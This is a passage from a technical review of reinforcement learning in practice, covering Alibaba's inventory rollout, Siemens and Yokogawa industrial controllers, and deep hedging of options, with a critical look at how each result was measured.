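|---|---|---|---|
| Independent daily demand, 20 histories | 8.9 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 44.6 / 26.4 |
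| Demand linked from day to day, 20 histories | 12.7 / 7.5 | 19.4 / 10.7 | 7.1 / 6.6 |
| Demand linked from day to day, 10 histories | 15.1 / 8.3 | 16.8 / 10.9 | 9.5 / 9.7 |

The target helped in eight of the nine comparisons. But customers in these tests waited for late deliveries, which Alibaba's real customers mostly don't do, and base-stock rules work best when customers wait.

Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons why the target helps. It prevents obvious mistakes early in training, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is full. It also keeps stock within a narrower range, so each situation comes up more often and the learner's value estimates improve faster.

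A test on Alibaba's records is more relevant. The company trained policies on 90 days of data for 50,000 products and tested them on a later period, after ten tuning trials for each version. It measured the *stockout rate*, the share of days on which a product ran out, and the *turnover time*, which is average stock divided by average daily sales. A product that averages 300 units in stock and sells 10 a day has a turnover time of 30 days. In training, one percentage point of stockouts counted roughly as much as two days of turnover time. The table combines the two measures at that rate and shows how many days worse each version scored than the best one.

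| What the network outputs | DDPG | Differentiable simulator |
|---|---|---|
| An order | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| A stock target | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| Coefficients for an order | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Coefficients for a stock target | 0 | 4.1 |

With built-in structure, DDPG went from by far the worst method to the best. The differentiable simulator needed less of that structure, and did worse with coefficients than without them. The best versions of the two methods differ by only 1.6 days, and the results have no margins of error, so this test is much better evidence that the built-in structure helps than that DDPG beats the differentiable simulator.

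### Alibaba's rollout

Alibaba chose DDPG with coefficients for a stock target and introduced it in stages. Each stage used a different comparison.

| Period | Products under the new policy | Compared with | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | Other imported products, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83% |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old methods | −1 day imported, −2 days domestic | No distinguishable difference |
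| July–August 2025 | All imported products | Same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

The 2024 pilot used difference-in-differences, as DiDi did after its rollout:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{pilot}_{\text{after}} - \text{pilot}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

If turnover time fell from 70 to 55 days in the pilot and from 40 to 35 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be $-15 - (-5) = -10$ days. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a busy month. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy.

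That is doubtful here, because Alibaba picked the pilot products for their serious inventory problems. A product with 70 days of stock after a failed promotion will probably sell down under any reasonable policy, while one with a normal 40 days has no surplus to clear. Difference-in-differences counts all of that recovery as an effect of RL. Starting with these products was sensible, since they had the most to gain, but 9.53 days is a poor prediction for Alibaba's other products.

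By April 2025, too few products remained on the old methods to repeat the comparison. Alibaba instead simulated what those methods would have ordered that month, using actual delivery times, and compared the simulation with the new policy's real results. The figures of one and two days therefore depend on a simulation whose errors affect only the old methods' side of the comparison. At the ETA factory, an error of this kind may have exaggerated RL's advantage. Alibaba could have checked for this by also simulating the new policy and comparing that simulation with its real results, but Xie and colleagues report no such check. Keeping a small random sample of products on the old methods would have been even better, as Amazon's trial shows.

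Among domestic products, the reduction was largest for the fastest sellers, at four days, and smallest for the slowest, at 0.6 days. Xie and colleagues say the gain was larger for domestic products partly because the old method used for them was cruder.

The financial estimate is based on the same simulation. Assuming an average stock worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba calculates that it can hold 350 million yuan less, which saves about 13.3 million yuan (roughly \$2 million) a year in the cost of capital. The estimate excludes other possible savings, such as warehouse space, but is modest for a system that manages over a million product-warehouse combinations.

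The 20% fall between the summers of 2024 and 2025 doesn't depend on a simulation, but other changes during the year could have caused some of it. Xie and colleagues chose July and August because Tmall has no major promotions then. They use the result mainly as evidence that the policy stayed stable after retraining. It is better evidence for that than for any particular saving.

By October 2025, Alibaba had extended the policy to all of its own stock on Tmall, more than 100,000 products, each managed separately at about 20 main warehouses.

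### Which training method is better?

Amazon and Alibaba each adopted the method that did best in their own tests. *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) provides outside support for Amazon's choice, training through the simulator. Alvo and colleagues tested this method on problems for which researchers already knew the lowest possible cost or a close bound on it. On six of these problems, all twelve sets of hyperparameters produced costs as close to the lowest possible as Alvo and colleagues could measure. Gijsbrechts and colleagues had earlier applied A3C to the same six problems, and their costs were 3.0–6.7% above the lowest possible, even with the best of 250 hyperparameter sets for each problem.

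The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. Alvo and colleagues could generate as many demand histories as they liked for these problems, while Xie and colleagues used as few as ten. With so few, the differentiable simulator fits quirks of those histories. DDPG gets more out of a small set because it breaks each history into many separate steps and learns from all of them. Xie and colleagues find that the differentiable simulator does at least as well as DDPG once it has enough histories.

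That doesn't explain why DDPG won at Alibaba, which had 50,000 histories for training. Xie and colleagues say the reasons there may be different, and note that the real data has far more inputs. The comparisons that favoured Amazon's method never gave the general-purpose algorithms a built-in stock target. A fair test would run both methods with the same structure and number of tuning trials on public data such as the Ecuadorian grocery sales.

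Alvo and colleagues list three conditions for training through a simulator: the equations must be known, past records must show the external events, and costs must change smoothly with the orders. DDPG and PPO don't need this smoothness, which is lost when every delivery has a fixed charge, because the cost then jumps between ordering nothing and ordering one unit.

### Specialised rules

Ordering rules that researchers derived by hand for a particular problem still compete well with general-purpose RL. Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested A3C on three classic problems: lost sales, choosing between a fast and a cheap supplier, and a warehouse that serves several shops. A3C matched the best specialised rules, but only after extensive tuning, and its policies were hard to interpret. Some specialised rules for lost sales come very close to the lowest possible cost, so RL has little room to improve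 on them. For a warehouse with several shops, Alvo and colleagues cite a later study in which an established rule often beat PPO.

Gijsbrechts and colleagues see the most promise for RL where no good specialised rule exists. Large retailers are often in that position, with uncertain lead times and demand that depends on promotions, seasons and competitors' prices. But in *AI in Inventory Management*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2026) call deep RL's practical results in inventory control so far "mixed".

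## Company reports: gas turbines and chemical plants

Amazon and Alibaba described their inventory trials in enough detail for outsiders to judge the comparisons, but makers of industrial equipment publish much less. Siemens has worked on RL for gas turbines for about two decades, and in 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa used an RL controller to run part of a chemical plant. Customers have kept both systems for years, but the figures for their benefits come from the companies that sell or use them.

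### What a gas turbine controller has to balance

A power-station gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to turn a generator. Temperatures in the combustion chamber reach about 1,600 °C. Very hot flames produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, so modern turbines mix the gas with air before it burns, which avoids the hottest spots. This makes the flame less steady, and the pressure in the chamber can then fluctuate rapidly. Engineers call this *humming*, and strong humming damages the turbine. A small pilot flame steadies the main one but adds to emissions, as Siemens engineers explain in *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control for Variable Engine Operating Conditions* (2018).

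The controller must distribute the fuel among the burners so that emissions, humming and wear stay acceptable while the turbine delivers the power the grid needs. The best distribution changes with the weather, the load and the composition of the gas. Specialists traditionally retune each turbine by hand, often when the season changes.

### Why the learner can't experiment freely

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the danger with a very simple simulated turbine. Its state consists of the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. At each step the controller can raise or lower the fuel by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming and the reward are then

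$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right) \qquad\qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

More fuel produces more power and increases the reward, while humming reduces it. The humming grows at every step when the fuel level is above 0.5. A reward below −1 represents damage.

Suppose the fuel is at 0.95 and the humming at 0.5. The reward for reaching this state is 3.61, about three times what the best policy earns on average, but damage is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 8.0 after seven steps and the reward falls to −1.06. If the humming had started at 0.4, the same cuts would have narrowly prevented the damage. The rewards for the two starting states differ by less than 0.01, so a learner that tries random actions gets almost no warning.

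Hans and colleagues' solution is to explore gradually outwards from a safe region and switch to a *backup policy* in unfamiliar states. The backup can be the plant's existing controller, if that is safe, or a policy trained with a modified Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[\, r,\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \,\right]$$

The ordinary equation adds up future rewards, so a large reward now can outweigh damage later. This version gives the worst reward still to come, assuming the backup policy avoids damage as well as possible. For the state with humming at 0.5, that is about −2. In two simulated experiments the learner never crossed the damage limit, and policies trained on its data earned at least 97% of the best possible reward. But this turbine had only two variables and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues leave more complicated systems as an open problem.

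### Learning from turbine records

Siemens relied mainly on operating data for its real turbines. Steffen Udluft, one of the developers, explains in Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017) that with the RL methods of the early 2000s, a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply enough data.

Schaefer, Udluft and Zimmermann (2007), in *The Recurrent Control Neural Network*, describe a method that needs much less. In the first step, a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, learns from the records how the system responds to its controls:

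$$s_t = \tanh(A s_{t-1} + B x_t + D a_t + \theta) \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = C s_t$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the sensor readings, $a_t$ for the control settings and $s_t$ for the memory. Training adjusts the weights $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\theta$ until the predicted readings match the recorded ones.

In the second step, the engineers freeze those weights and attach a small policy network that chooses $a_t$ from the memory and the current readings. They then train the policy through the frozen model to maximise the predicted rewards, much as Amazon trained its inventory policy through a simulator. Amazon could write down most of its simulator's equations, but Siemens had to learn its model from data, so a policy can get high predicted rewards by exploiting the model's errors.

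Schaefer and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car. It got the car up the hill in 104 steps, matching the best solution they could find by hand. Schaefer and Udluft also published a paper on gas turbine control that year with Daniel Schneegass and Volkmar Sterzing. Hans and colleagues cite that paper for its results in simulation. A patent application by Schafer and Sterzing covers the two-step method and lists gas turbines as a use.

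The network needs a memory because some readings arrive late. *Recurrent Neural State Estimation in Domains with Long-Term Dependencies* (Duell, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulated turbine in which humming responds immediately to a change in the pilot flame, while the emissions reading responds after a long delay and blurs together emissions from several moments. A controller without a memory could strengthen the pilot flame and detect the drop in humming but miss the later rise in emissions. Information also tends to fade as it passes through many steps of a network's memory. Duell and colleagues added connections that skip four steps at a time, which cut the prediction error by almost two-thirds when emissions readings were 30 steps late.

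Even with a good model, training can produce a bad policy, which could reduce a real turbine's output or break its hardware. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, found that longer training didn't remove this risk. In their simulation, policy quality kept fluctuating through 2,500 rounds. They therefore trained 25 policies separately, let each propose an action, and used the proposal with the most others close to it. A single bad policy then has little influence, and all the groups of 25 performed reliably in the turbine simulation.

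Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used 40,000 observations of 30 variables from a real turbine. They trained a model on these records and used it in place of the turbine in their experiment. They could therefore compare learning methods on realistic data, but they couldn't tell how a policy would perform on the turbine itself.

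### The Industrial Benchmark

Few outside researchers have access to data like these. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues therefore released the Industrial Benchmark, a free simulator described in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017). It reproduces the difficulties Siemens researchers had encountered with gas and wind turbines but doesn't imitate any particular machine.

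The policy adjusts three controls called velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. An outside setpoint, such as the demand for power, changes how the system behaves. The policy sees only six of the 20 values that determine what happens next. Its reward is

$$r = -\text{consumption} - 3 \times \text{fatigue}$$

Consumption depends mainly on an operating cost $\theta$, and fatigue on a basic level $f^b$. With setpoint $p$, velocity $v$ and gain $g$, these are

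$$\theta = \exp\left(\frac{2p + 4v + 2.5g}{100}\right) \qquad\qquad f^b = \max\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100} - 0.01g^2\right)$$

If all three values are 50, the operating cost is 70 and the basic fatigue is 61. Lowering the velocity to 40 cuts the cost to 47 but raises the basic fatigue to 75. The fatigue rises at once, while the saving appears in the readings five to nine steps later, so the first readings show only the harm. Hidden variables also determine how much of the basic fatigue counts, from a third to all of it. The extra fatigue therefore lowers the reward by between 14 and 43, while the saving raises it by 23, and the policy has to infer from past readings whether the change is worthwhile.

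The simulator also has a version of the runaway humming. If one hidden variable reaches 1.2, it starts growing by 10% per step, and fatigue stays high until the policy moves the controls back to a narrow range. The shift control works best when it swings back and forth in a 24-step cycle, so no fixed setting is optimal.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (Hein, Udluft and colleagues, 2017) compares three methods using 100,000 recorded steps of random actions. The table gives averages over ten setpoints, with ten runs of each method.

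| Method | How it chooses an action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| PSO-P | Searches a learned model for the best 50-step plan at every step | −159.8 |
| Recurrent control network | Uses a policy trained through the same model | −167.0 |
| NFQ | Uses a value function learned from the records | −170.7 |
| Best possible | Knows all future random events | −145.5 |

The planner did best, as a planner later did in the balloon simulator, but it needed almost eight seconds on 96 processors for each decision. NFQ's policies improved for 30 to 40 rounds of training and then deteriorated until they could no longer control the system. Nothing in the training showed when to stop, so the researchers had to score the policy from every round in the learned model and keep the best one. NFQ therefore needed a model to choose a policy, even though it learns without one.

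No turbine operator would allow random actions, even though they give a learner unusually informative records. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses records from existing controllers of varying quality. Its method scores policies with learned models and keeps the policies close to the recorded behaviour. In most tests, it was more dependable than three methods that learned a value function.

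### Policies that engineers can read

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will do in an unusual situation, so the Siemens group also looked for policies that engineers could read as short formulas. One controller in the 2020 study is such a policy, with very few parameters. The researchers found it with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates, scores each in a learned model, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make new ones.

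Mountain Car gives a sense of what a simple formula might cost in performance. One well-known rule is to drive at full power in whichever direction the car is already moving:

$$a = \text{sign}(\text{velocity})$$

This rule takes 125 steps to get up the hill, 20% more than Schaefer and colleagues' neural network. On a turbine, an operator might accept a loss of that size for a rule that engineers can check against the machine's limits before switching it on. But the turbine controller Siemens Energy now sells uses a neural network.

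### Siemens's turbines in service

The first commercial version, GT-ACO, needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it could make useful changes, according to Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In one test, an expert set the turbine by hand for the lowest possible NOx emissions. GT-ACO then took over, and emissions fell by another 20% within two minutes. The expert's settings are a respectable baseline, but this is a single anecdote from the head of the project, with no figures for humming or for the following weeks. By the end of 2017, Siemens had pilot installations in the United States and South Korea.

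The best-documented customer is the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), which developed its version with Siemens Energy. A Siemens Energy executive describes the first five turbines, at the M station in Jebel Ali, in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*. Output rose by up to 3.5 megawatts (MW) per turbine, and NOx fell by as much as 10%.

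The controller has two modules, and only one of them uses RL. The performance module uses physics to calculate the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, which is too hot to measure directly, and adjusts the turbine to recover power lost through ageing. The RL module adjusts the fuel distribution to limit emissions and humming. Most of the extra power therefore probably comes from the performance module, although steadier combustion may make it easier to run the turbine hotter.

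DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) reports that 14 turbines together produce 28.9 MW more with the controller, or about 2.1 MW each, and save 8.72 million dirhams (\$2.4 million) a year in operating costs. In 2019, Zawya reported an expected saving of 17 million dirhams a year at the M station alone. The two figures may cover different savings, but the 2019 forecast looks optimistic.

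NOx emissions from the 14 turbines fell by 22.9 tonnes a year. A 10% reduction would mean that each turbine had emitted only about 16 tonnes a year beforehand, which is very little for large turbines in regular use, so the average reduction was probably well below 10%. DEWA doesn't mention RL or explain how it calculated any of these figures.

Siemens Energy now sells the system as GT Auto Tuner. According to the company's page *GT Auto Tuner*, the learned policy supplements the turbine's normal controls, and engineers tested it at the company's Berlin plant before putting it into service. On the page, the company promises about 10% less NOx but doesn't give the number of installations.

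Vendors report similar results for other automatic tuners. GE Digital (2022) gives reductions of 10–14% for a product that uses machine learning to find the best flame temperatures and fuel distribution, but doesn't describe the product as RL. VBR Turbine Partners' *VBR Autotune LM engine optimizer* (2025) says that more than 100 turbines worldwide have used another automatic tuner, AutoTune, since 2010. A gain over manual tuning could therefore come from automation of any kind. Siemens would have to compare its product with one of these tuners to show that RL is better.

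### Yokogawa's distillation column

Yokogawa's best-known RL controller operates two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column uses heat to separate liquids with different boiling points. Plant staff had adjusted these valves by hand because, according to Yokogawa (2022), existing automatic methods could not do the job.

The most common automatic method, PID control, sets a valve according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* explains that PID control becomes difficult with large disturbances or long delays. If a valve takes 20 minutes to affect the liquid level, for example, a PID controller may keep opening it during the wait, and the level then overshoots its target.

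Yokogawa developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP splits a decision about many valves into smaller ones and limits how much the policy can change in each update. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) reports that FKDPP learns a control strategy in about 30 trials. These trials can take place in a simulator instead of on the plant. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a procedure in which a program builds the simulator from two years of plant records and FKDPP trains in it. The small number of trials saves computing time, but the result still depends on the simulator's accuracy, which was the weak point at the ETA factory.

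The first trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after it had run the column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40%.

That percentage applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If this task accounted for a tenth of a plant's steam, the plant would save 4% overall. The saving was also measured against an earlier period of manual operation, so changes in production or weather could have contributed. Even if the whole saving came from the controller, it would combine the benefit of automating the valves with any benefit of using RL. A fairer baseline would be model predictive control on the same two valves, tuned with the same care. Yokogawa's statement that existing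 methods couldn't do the job may be correct, but the company has a commercial interest in making it because it sells the RL controller.

Yokogawa has since extended FKDPP to other sites and products. In February 2023, it began selling a version for small industrial controllers. In October 2025, it announced that several RL controllers had entered service at a large gas facility owned by Aramco, the Saudi oil company. In the project PTQ describes, engineers put the trained policy into CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's system for controlling whole plants.

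### Long operation as evidence

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that the Yokkaichi controller has stayed in use since its adoption. Long use is evidence of reliability, even without a good measurement of savings. The run of almost a year on the column covered every season, whereas the ETA policy ran for three days. Over several years, sensors also drift, equipment wears and raw materials vary. Staff would probably have stopped using a controller that often spoiled the product or needed them to intervene, because they already knew how to operate the valves by hand.

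DEWA's expansion from five turbines to 14 is similar evidence that the controller is dependable enough for daily use, but weaker evidence that the RL module is worth its cost. DEWA helped develop the controller, and its reputation is partly tied to it. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy to upgrade Jebel Ali power plant* also describes the 2020 order for four more turbines as part of a package that included a new control system, generator services and long-term maintenance. A customer could want that package even if the RL module contributed little.

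Jebel Ali would be a good place to measure the RL module's effect, since at least nine of its turbines are the same model. DEWA could leave the performance module running on every turbine, switch off the RL module on a few randomly chosen ones each day, and compare their emissions and humming with the others'.

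## Historical backtests: hedging in finance

Years of recorded option prices are publicly available, so researchers outside the banks can test a hedging policy on real data, which they could not do with a gas turbine controller. Most published evidence on RL in hedging comes from these backtests and from simulations. In the backtests, simple rules sometimes match or outperform the learned policies. JP Morgan has used a learned policy to hedge real options, but little is public about how well it works.

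### Hedging an option

A *call option* gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a future date. Suppose a bank sells a 30-day call with a strike of 100 on a share that costs 100 today. The bank owes 10 if the share ends at 110, and nothing if it ends below 100. The bank *hedges* this risk by holding some shares, whose gains offset what it may owe.

The textbook rule comes from the Black-Scholes model of 1973. It tells the bank to hold a number of shares equal to the option's *delta*, which is how much the option's value changes when the share price rises by 1. If interest rates are zero, the delta of a call is

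$$\Delta = N(d_1), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + \sigma^2\tau/2}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike, $\tau$ the remaining time in years and $\sigma$ the volatility, a measure of how much the price moves in a year. $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a volatility of 20%, the option in the example is worth 2.29 and its delta is 0.511, so the bank holds 0.511 shares.

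Delta changes whenever the share price does, so the hedge is exact only if the bank adjusts it continuously. If the bank adjusts it once a day and the price jumps overnight from 100 to 105, the option rises by 3.33 to 5.62, but the bank's shares gain only 2.56, so the bank loses 0.77. A fall to 95 would cost it about 0.81. On a day when the price stays at 100, the bank gains 0.04 because the option has less time left. In the model, these small gains offset the large losses on average, but they may not in a given month.

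Trading costs make the problem harder. After the jump to 105, delta is 0.814, so the bank has to buy another 0.303 shares, and it will sell them if the price falls back. At 0.1% per trade, the purchase alone costs 0.03, nearly as much as the bank earns on a quiet day. Trading less often saves money but allows larger errors, and the formula for delta doesn't include trading costs.

In 1997 Elizabeth Whalley and Paul Wilmott derived a correction for this. The bank trades only when its holding is outside a band around delta, and then only enough to reach the edge of the band. The band's width grows with the cube root of the trading cost, so it doubles when the cost rises eightfold.

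### What deep hedging trains

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, replaced the formula with a neural network. Two of the four researchers worked at JP Morgan. On each trading day $k$, the network receives market information, such as prices and volatilities, and the bank's current holding $\delta_{k-1}$. It outputs the new holding $\delta_k$. The bank's profit or loss when the option expires is

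$$PL = p_0 - Z + \sum_k \delta_k (S_{k+1} - S_k) - \sum_k c_k(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})$$

where $p_0$ is the price the bank received for the option and $Z$ is what it owes the buyer. The first sum is the gain on the shares and the second is the cost of trading. The same formula works for a whole portfolio of options, and the bank can hedge with several instruments at once.

The training program simulates many price paths and calculates the final profit or loss on each. It then adjusts the network to reduce a measure of risk, computing gradients through the simulator, as Amazon's inventory method does. The engineers have to supply the simulated market, the trading costs and the measure of risk.

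### Expected shortfall

The measure of risk matters because no affordable hedge removes all the risk. Buehler and colleagues cite a proof that, with Black-Scholes prices and proportional trading costs, the cheapest way for the seller of a call to guarantee protection is to buy the whole share. In the example, the bank would need 100 to be certain of covering an option worth 2.29.

Many deep hedging papers use *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst share $q$ of outcomes. For a loss $L$, it is

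$$\text{ES}_q(L) = \min_b \left\{\, b + \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - b,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The minimum occurs where $b$ separates the worst outcomes from the rest. This form is convenient for training because the program can adjust the single number $b$ together with the network's weights.

Suppose that one hedge trades rarely and another trades often, and that each has ten equally likely losses.

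| Hedge | Losses in the ten outcomes | Average loss | Expected shortfall, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades rarely | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Trades often | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

For the first hedge, $b = 6$ gives $6 + 5 \times 0.4 = 8$, the average of its two worst losses. A policy trained to minimise the average loss would trade rarely, while one trained on expected shortfall would trade often, even though its average loss would be 30% higher.

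Buehler and colleagues measured the cost of this caution in a simulated market with changing volatility. A price of 1.69 covered the average payout on a 30-day call option. A seller had to charge 1.94 to break even on average in the worst half of outcomes, and 3.49 to break even on average in the worst 1%.

### Whether deep hedging is RL

Buehler and colleagues describe their method as reinforcement learning, but it lacks some of the usual features, such as a value function. Because it trains through the simulator, it doesn't need to try random trades. The hedger's trades also have no effect on share prices.

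But the hedger does change its own holding, and with trading costs, today's holding affects what tomorrow's adjustment will cost. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that this dependence makes hedging a full RL problem. Without trading costs, and with a reward that adds up from day to day, each day's hedge is a separate decision and a contextual bandit is enough. Deep hedging with costs is therefore RL in the same broad sense as Amazon's inventory policy, whose orders change Amazon's stock but not its customers' demand.

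Other researchers have used more conventional RL for the same task. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[C^2] - \mathbb{E}[C]^2}$$

where $C$ is the total cost of hedging, the square root is its standard deviation, and $c$ sets how much the hedger dislikes risk. They train one value function for the expected cost and another for the expected squared cost. They also had to choose when the learner gets its reward. If the reward includes only cash payments, the learner doesn't find out what the option cost until it expires. Cao and colleagues got good results by estimating the option's value at every step, even when their valuation model didn't match the simulated prices.

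Expected shortfall is harder to combine with a value function. Whether a loss belongs to the worst 20% depends on the final total, so a hedger that has already lost 5 may need a different trade from one that has gained 5, even if both hold the same shares in the same market. The state therefore has to include the profit so far. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) include it in *Distributional Deep Hedging* and learn the whole distribution of the final profit through its quantiles, as Loon's balloon policy did with its returns. A bank can then apply different risk measures to one learned distribution instead of training a new value function for each. In simulations, their directly trained policies came within 2% of reference solutions.

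### Results in simulated markets

Without trading costs, learned hedges mostly match textbook hedges. In the market with changing volatility, the network of Buehler and colleagues performed very much like the hedge derived from that market's equations. Hientzsch (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging*, similarly found that RL and training through a simulator both matched delta when volatility was constant and Bartlett's delta when it varied. Bartlett's delta allows for volatility moving together with the share price. These results confirm that the training works, but they give a bank no reason to switch to learned hedges.

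Deep hedging ought to help in markets with trading costs. Buehler and colleagues say it outperforms the standard solution in these markets, but their experiments with costs measure how much more the bank has to charge and don't directly compare profits with those of a delta hedge. The extra charge grew with roughly the two-thirds power of the trading cost, so eight times the cost quadrupled it. Theorists had already derived this relationship for an ordinary option in a Black-Scholes market. The network also reproduced it in a market with two hedging instruments, for which no such result existed.

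The method can also handle larger portfolios, with some loss of accuracy. For options on five unrelated shares, one network had an average squared error of 1.13, while the errors of five separate copies of a single-share hedge would have totalled about 1.00.

A policy may fit its simulated market too closely and do worse in a different one. Hientzsch trained policies with constant volatility and tested them in a market where volatility varied. The policies still matched Bartlett's delta on average cost, but their results varied much more, a serious fault in a hedge, which is meant to reduce variation. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *Hedging Barrier Options Using Reinforcement Learning*, report more encouraging results for barrier options, which start or stop being valid when the share crosses a set price. Their policies were fairly robust to the assumed price process and traded less than traditional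 hedges, although the tests included no trading costs. The danger of overfitting may therefore depend on the type of option and on how the hedger measures risk.

### Removing false profit opportunities

A simulated market can also offer profits that don't exist in reality. Suppose a simulated share rises by 2 with probability 0.6 and falls by 2 with probability 0.4. It gains 0.4 on average, so a policy can improve its score by buying extra shares, even if it has no option to hedge. If the score measures only average profit and trading costs are low enough, the policy will buy as many shares as it can. The upward trend may come only from a few good years in the data used to build the simulator.

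Buehler and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by simulating prices with no average gain. A simulator built from real records usually does have trends. A later paper from JP Morgan researchers with the same main title, *Deep Hedging* (2021), removes them by changing the probabilities of the simulated paths. The program first trains a policy that has nothing to hedge and records its profit $G_i$ on each path $i$. With an exponential measure of risk, the new probabilities are

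$$p_i' \propto p_i\, e^{-\lambda G_i}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the policy's dislike of risk. Paths on which the policy made money become less likely. In the example, the best holding $a$ satisfies $0.6\,e^{-2\lambda a} = 0.4\,e^{2\lambda a}$. The two sides are also the new weights of the two outcomes, so each gets a probability of 0.5 and the average gain disappears. If trading costs money, a small trend can remain, because no strategy can profit from it.

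This prevents a hedging policy from speculating, but it doesn't make the simulated volatility or price jumps realistic. It can also remove real profits. Buehler and colleagues note that option sellers usually make money on average, in return for occasional drastic losses.

### Backtests on recorded prices

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) tested RL on S&P 500 index options from 2015 to 2023. For each test year, Zernikov trained an actor-critic policy on data ending two years earlier and used the year in between to choose the best version. The hedger owned a call, sold the index short against it, and adjusted the position daily for 21 trading days. The reward penalised each day's loss and ignored gains. The table compares the policy with a delta hedge also updated daily.

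| Year | Difference in reward | Variance of the downside | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +1.95 | −55% | −16% |
| 2016 | +1.30 | −35% | −3% |
| 2017 | +0.41 | −15% | +21% |
| 2018 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | +1.21 | −43% | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.50 | −49% | −1% |
| 2021 | +1.67 | −36% | +15% |
| 2022 | −1.91 | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | +0.10 | −15% | +69% |

The reward improved significantly in five of the years and worsened significantly in 2022. Downside variance fell significantly in seven of the years, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes improved significantly only in 2021. Total variance changed significantly only in 2023, when it increased.

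On average, the policy sold 2–10% less of the index than delta hedging required. When the index falls, traders usually expect more volatility, which limits the fall in a call's price. The call then loses less than Black-Scholes predicts with fixed volatility, so a full delta hedge sells too much of the index.

In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%, and changes in volatility did little to support call prices. On days when the index and the call both fell, the policy's hedge recovered 92% of the call's loss and the delta hedge recovered 101%. In 2023 delta hedging worked unusually well, while the policy's smaller hedge sometimes produced large unexpected gains, which increased its variance just as unexpected losses would.

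This is good evidence that the policy learned a real feature of the market, but weaker evidence for using RL. Zernikov set trading costs to zero, which removes the main reason for deep hedging. A much simpler correction might also have worked. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) describes a test by Ruf and Wang in which hedging calls with 0.9 times delta and puts with 1.1 times delta beat 14 of 16 models, including all the neural networks, with daily rebalancing, and all 16 with rebalancing every two days. That test also had no trading costs and evaluated hedges one period at a time. Zernikov compared RL only with plain delta, so it is unknown whether RL would have beaten a fixed factor of 0.9.

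*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) did include trading costs and a stronger baseline. The study used Bitcoin options from 2020 to 2024, with hourly hedging and a round-trip trading cost of 0.05%. It compared three neural networks trained on expected shortfall with delta hedging and Whalley and Wilmott's no-trade band. The table gives averages per option for one day, except in the column for the worst 5%.

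| Method | Profit | Average of the worst 5% | Trading cost | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | −\$38.82 | −\$885 | \$9.70 | 20.4 |
| Band around delta | −\$30.16 | −\$864 | \$7.91 | 2.5 |
| Neural networks | −\$47 to −\$51 | −\$966 to −\$995 | \$9.43 to \$9.97 | 20.4 |

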